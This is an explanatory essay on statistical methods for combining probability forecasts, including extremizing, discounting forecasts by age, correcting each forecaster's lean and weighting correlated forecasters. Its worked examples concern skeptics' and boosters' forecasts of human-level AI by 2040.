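Extremizing raises the odds of the pooled forecast to the power *a*. Good Judgment used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. An exponent of 1.5 turns a pooled forecast of 70% into 78%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a similarly simple formula with one adjustable parameter from a model of how experts estimate probabilities.

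One reason to extremize a combined forecast is that each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and separate evidence lowers each forecast to 25%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of one third, so together they justify odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. The mean forecast is 25%, and raising its odds to the power 2 gives 10%. If both people had read the same report, 25% would already be right and the power should be 1.

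The formula takes 50% as its starting point, which makes it dangerous to use for long-run AI risk. With a power of 1.5, it lowers the mean from 10% to 3.6% and the geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.23%. In both cases it counts the pool's distance from 50% as evidence that several people found separately, although most people would give an unprecedented catastrophe a low probability before hearing any evidence.

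Extremizing can make calibration worse when forecasters share a biased prior, according to *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*. The paper's proposed method is to ask each forecaster what she thinks the others' average will be, use the answers to estimate the shared prior, and push the pool away from that prior instead of away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, the 1.7% pool rises to 2.2% if the shared prior is 1% and falls to 1.0% if it is 5%. Because the direction depends on the prior, an organiser with no good estimate of it should not extremize.

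### Old forecasts and reaffirmed ones

Most pools give less weight to older forecasts. Good Judgment's formula used only the newest fifth of the forecasts on a question for ordinary teams, but the newest 73% for superforecasters, presumably because their older forecasts were still useful. Metaculus reduces a forecast's weight according to how many others have arrived since, so a forecast can still count after a year on a quiet question but lose almost all its weight within days on a busy one.

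Discounting forecasts by age penalizes people who were right early. Suppose a booster gives an event an 80% chance and never updates, while four others say 20% and renew their forecasts every month. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 32%. If a forecast's weight halves every six months after its last update, the booster's weight falls to a sixteenth after two years, and the combined forecast drops to 21% without any news. If the event then happens, the combined forecast's Brier score is 0.63 instead of 0.46. A skeptic who was right early would lose influence in the same way.

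The remedy is to ask forecasters for a dated reconfirmation, which distinguishes forecasts they still hold from ones they have neglected. Metaculus users can reaffirm a forecast by clicking a button. According to Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, reaffirming a forecast doesn't affect the user's own score, but it restores its weight in the combined forecast.

A click takes little thought, so an organiser who cares about one long-run question should ask for a little more, such as a number for today and a sentence on the most important news since the last entry. She should treat the answer as a current forecast but not count it as an additional one. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which deals with experts who seldom revise, argues that anyone who consults the same people repeatedly has to allow for the correlation between their answers over time.

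If a forecaster doesn't reply to a request for an update on a question with a deadline, the organiser can calculate what her original yearly chance implies for the time that remains, rather than only reducing the old forecast's weight. This keeps her judgement in the pool and removes the probability she assigned to time that has already passed. The adjusted forecast still leaves out what she would have learned from the news since then, so some discount for age is still fair.

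### Correcting a constant lean

Averaging forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that everyone shares. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compares pooling methods by their separate effects on bias, information and noise. If one forecaster's bias is steady, an organiser can remove it before pooling.

If a skeptic's odds are always a third of what they should be, multiplying them by three turns her 5% into 14%, her 25% into 50% and her 40% into 67%. Her forecasts are then as useful as those of an unbiased person with the same knowledge. If a booster's odds are always three times what they should be, the organiser divides them by three.

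There is good evidence for correcting each person's forecasts before combining them. Of the simpler methods compared in Turner et al. (2014), *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, the best corrected each person's forecasts and then averaged them in log odds (the logarithm of the odds). Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of simple averaging, and it did better on 86% of the problems. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* extends the method to whole probability distributions, using economists' forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. The same approach could shift a skeptic's or booster's full range of dates for human-level AI.

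The correction needs a fairly long record of resolved questions. Suppose the true factor is three and each event has about a 20% chance. After ten independent questions, the plausible range for the factor is about 0.6 to 14. After 50 it is about 1.5 to 6, and after 200 it is about 2 to 4. Questions about rare events are much less informative, because fifty questions about events with a 1% chance will usually produce one yes or none. A forecaster's lean on catastrophe questions is therefore practically impossible to measure.

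The method also fails if the forecaster's lean changes. A skeptic who studies her own record may start to correct herself, and multiplying her odds by three would then turn a well-judged 50% into 75%. The lean may also depend on the subject, as it did for the superforecasters who underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. An organiser should estimate the factor from past questions of the same kind, check whether it was similar in the earlier and later halves of the record, and apply a smaller correction if the new question differs in kind.

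### Ten skeptics with one argument

How much a person adds to a pool also depends on whether her errors resemble those of the others. Suppose A and B have no lean left, their typical errors are *σ*A and *σ*B, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The weight on A that makes the pool's expected squared error as small as possible is

*w*A = (*σ*B² − *ρσ*A*σ*B) / (*σ*A² + *σ*B² − 2*ρσ*A*σ*B)

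and B gets the rest. The table applies the formula to log odds. A's typical error is 1, which means her odds are off by a factor of about 2.7. B's is 1.5, a factor of about 4.5.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on A | Weight on B | Typical error of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 65% | 35% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

B is the worse forecaster, but still improves the pool as long as the correlation is below *σ*A/*σ*B, which is 0.67 here. Above that, the formula gives B a negative weight. Negative weights are too unreliable to use when the correlation is estimated, so the organiser should leave B out. Equal weights give an error of 0.90 at a correlation of zero, only slightly worse than the best weights. At a correlation of 0.5 they give 1.09, worse than using A alone.

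*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI forecasting system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen weight people by how much they contribute to the group's accuracy instead of by their own scores. Martin argues that an accurate forecaster who diverges from the consensus should get more weight because the divergence carries information the others lack.

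The same reasoning shows how little a crowd with one argument is worth. If *n* people are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. Ten skeptics with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than about 1.11. With a correlation of 0.5, ten are worth 1.8.

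Suppose ten skeptics say 1% because they all think current methods will stall, and one equally accurate dissenter says 20% for separate reasons. Averaging all 11 forecasts equally in log odds gives 1.3%. Counting the ten skeptics as 1.1 people gives the dissenter 48% of the weight and raises the combined forecast to 4.5%. The same calculation applies to ten boosters who all rely on one chart and a lone skeptic with separate evidence.

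A long-run question has no record from which to measure correlations between forecasters, so the organiser has to judge them from the forecasters' written reasons. She can list the main argument behind each forecast and give people who share an argument little more combined weight than one person. This method is rough because people who reached the same conclusion separately often cite the same famous argument for it.

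### Stubborn members in a discussion

Discussion can make forecasters' errors more alike and give a non-updater far more influence than anyone intended. Suppose one member of a group says 2% and never moves, while three others start at 30% and repeatedly adopt the group average. The first average is 23%, and once the three move there, the average falls to 17.75%. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the three are at 8.6% after five rounds and 3.6% after ten. The group approaches 2%, although the non-updater has offered no evidence. A member who stayed at 90% would pull the same group toward 90%.

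If one forecaster always stays at 2% and another at 60%, and everyone else repeatedly adopts the group average, the others end at 31%, whatever they believed at first. Real people usually move only part of the way to the average. If the three in the first example moved halfway each time, they would still move in the same direction but more slowly, reaching 9.4% after ten rounds.

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* found that people follow others substantially more when they see the group's average than when they see the individual estimates. Showing the median would prevent the slide in the first example, because the median of 2%, 30%, 30% and 30% is 30%.

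A person who resists the group may also be better informed. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed an experiment in which 144 people, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions about Switzerland. Participants gave a private estimate, saw the others' estimates or their average, and answered again. On average they moved about halfway towards the group, but some hardly moved at all.

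On four of the six questions, the people who resisted changing their estimates were much closer to the truth. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 km long, and the whole crowd's estimate was 302 km, while the resisters' was 714 km by one method and between 422 and 780 km by the others. Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that many people pictured a straight line, while the resisters had thought about the border's shape or remembered its length. Selecting people who said they were confident did not improve the estimates.

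These results offer limited support for giving weight to persistent skeptics and boosters. On the other two questions, the method found no distinct group of resisters. The resisters were mostly different people on different questions, so resistance was a sign of knowing something about the question rather than a lasting trait of better forecasters. They also resisted other people's guesses, not evidence, so a skeptic who ignores the group's average resembles them only if a surprising test result would change the skeptic's forecast.

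Pooling forecasts made before any discussion lets the organiser keep what a resister knows without letting her stubbornness spread. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones. Discussion can still bring out useful facts, and Good Judgment's teams did well, so it makes sense to collect a second round of forecasts afterwards. If the second pool has moved towards the member who changed least, and nobody can name a new fact or argument that explains the shift, the first pool is the better guide.

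### One skeptic and one booster

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an organiser wants a combined forecast of whether human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2040. A skeptic has said 5% for years, and a booster entered 80% at the end of 2022.

She first asks each of them privately for a current number and a reason. The skeptic reconfirms 5% and explains why recent results haven't changed her view. The booster doesn't reply. His 80% covered 18 years, of which 14 remain. If he assumed the same chance every year, his forecast is now 71%. He may have expected the chance to rise over time, in which case 71% is too low. A reply would settle this.

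She then checks both forecasters' records on resolved questions about AI capabilities. The skeptic's odds were typically too low by a factor of 3, and the booster's were too high by a factor of 2. Human-level AI by 2040 is related to those questions but is not the same kind of event, so she applies half of each correction on the log scale, multiplying the skeptic's odds by the square root of 3 and dividing the booster's by the square root of 2.

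| Stage | Skeptic | Booster | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As entered | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | 31% |
| After adjusting the old forecast | 5% | 71% | 38% | 27% |
| After half the correction for lean | 8% | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| After the full correction | 14% | 56% | 35% | 31% |

The full correction shrinks the gap between the two rules from 11 percentage points to 4. Measuring a forecaster's lean can therefore make the choice of pooling rule much less important.

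She gives the two equal weights because their records are too short to show that either is clearly more accurate after the corrections, and because they rely on different arguments. She doesn't give either less weight for keeping the same view. She doesn't extremize, since she has no evidence that pools on such questions are too cautious. She reports 36% if she thinks one of them has roughly the right model of AI progress, and 29% if she thinks each has part of the evidence.

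The other forecasters in the pool can matter more than any of this. Suppose nine of the skeptic's colleagues have the same lean and also enter 5% because of the same argument. Weighting everyone equally would give a mean of 13%. Counting the ten skeptics as 1.1 people gives 35%, close to the result with one skeptic and one booster.
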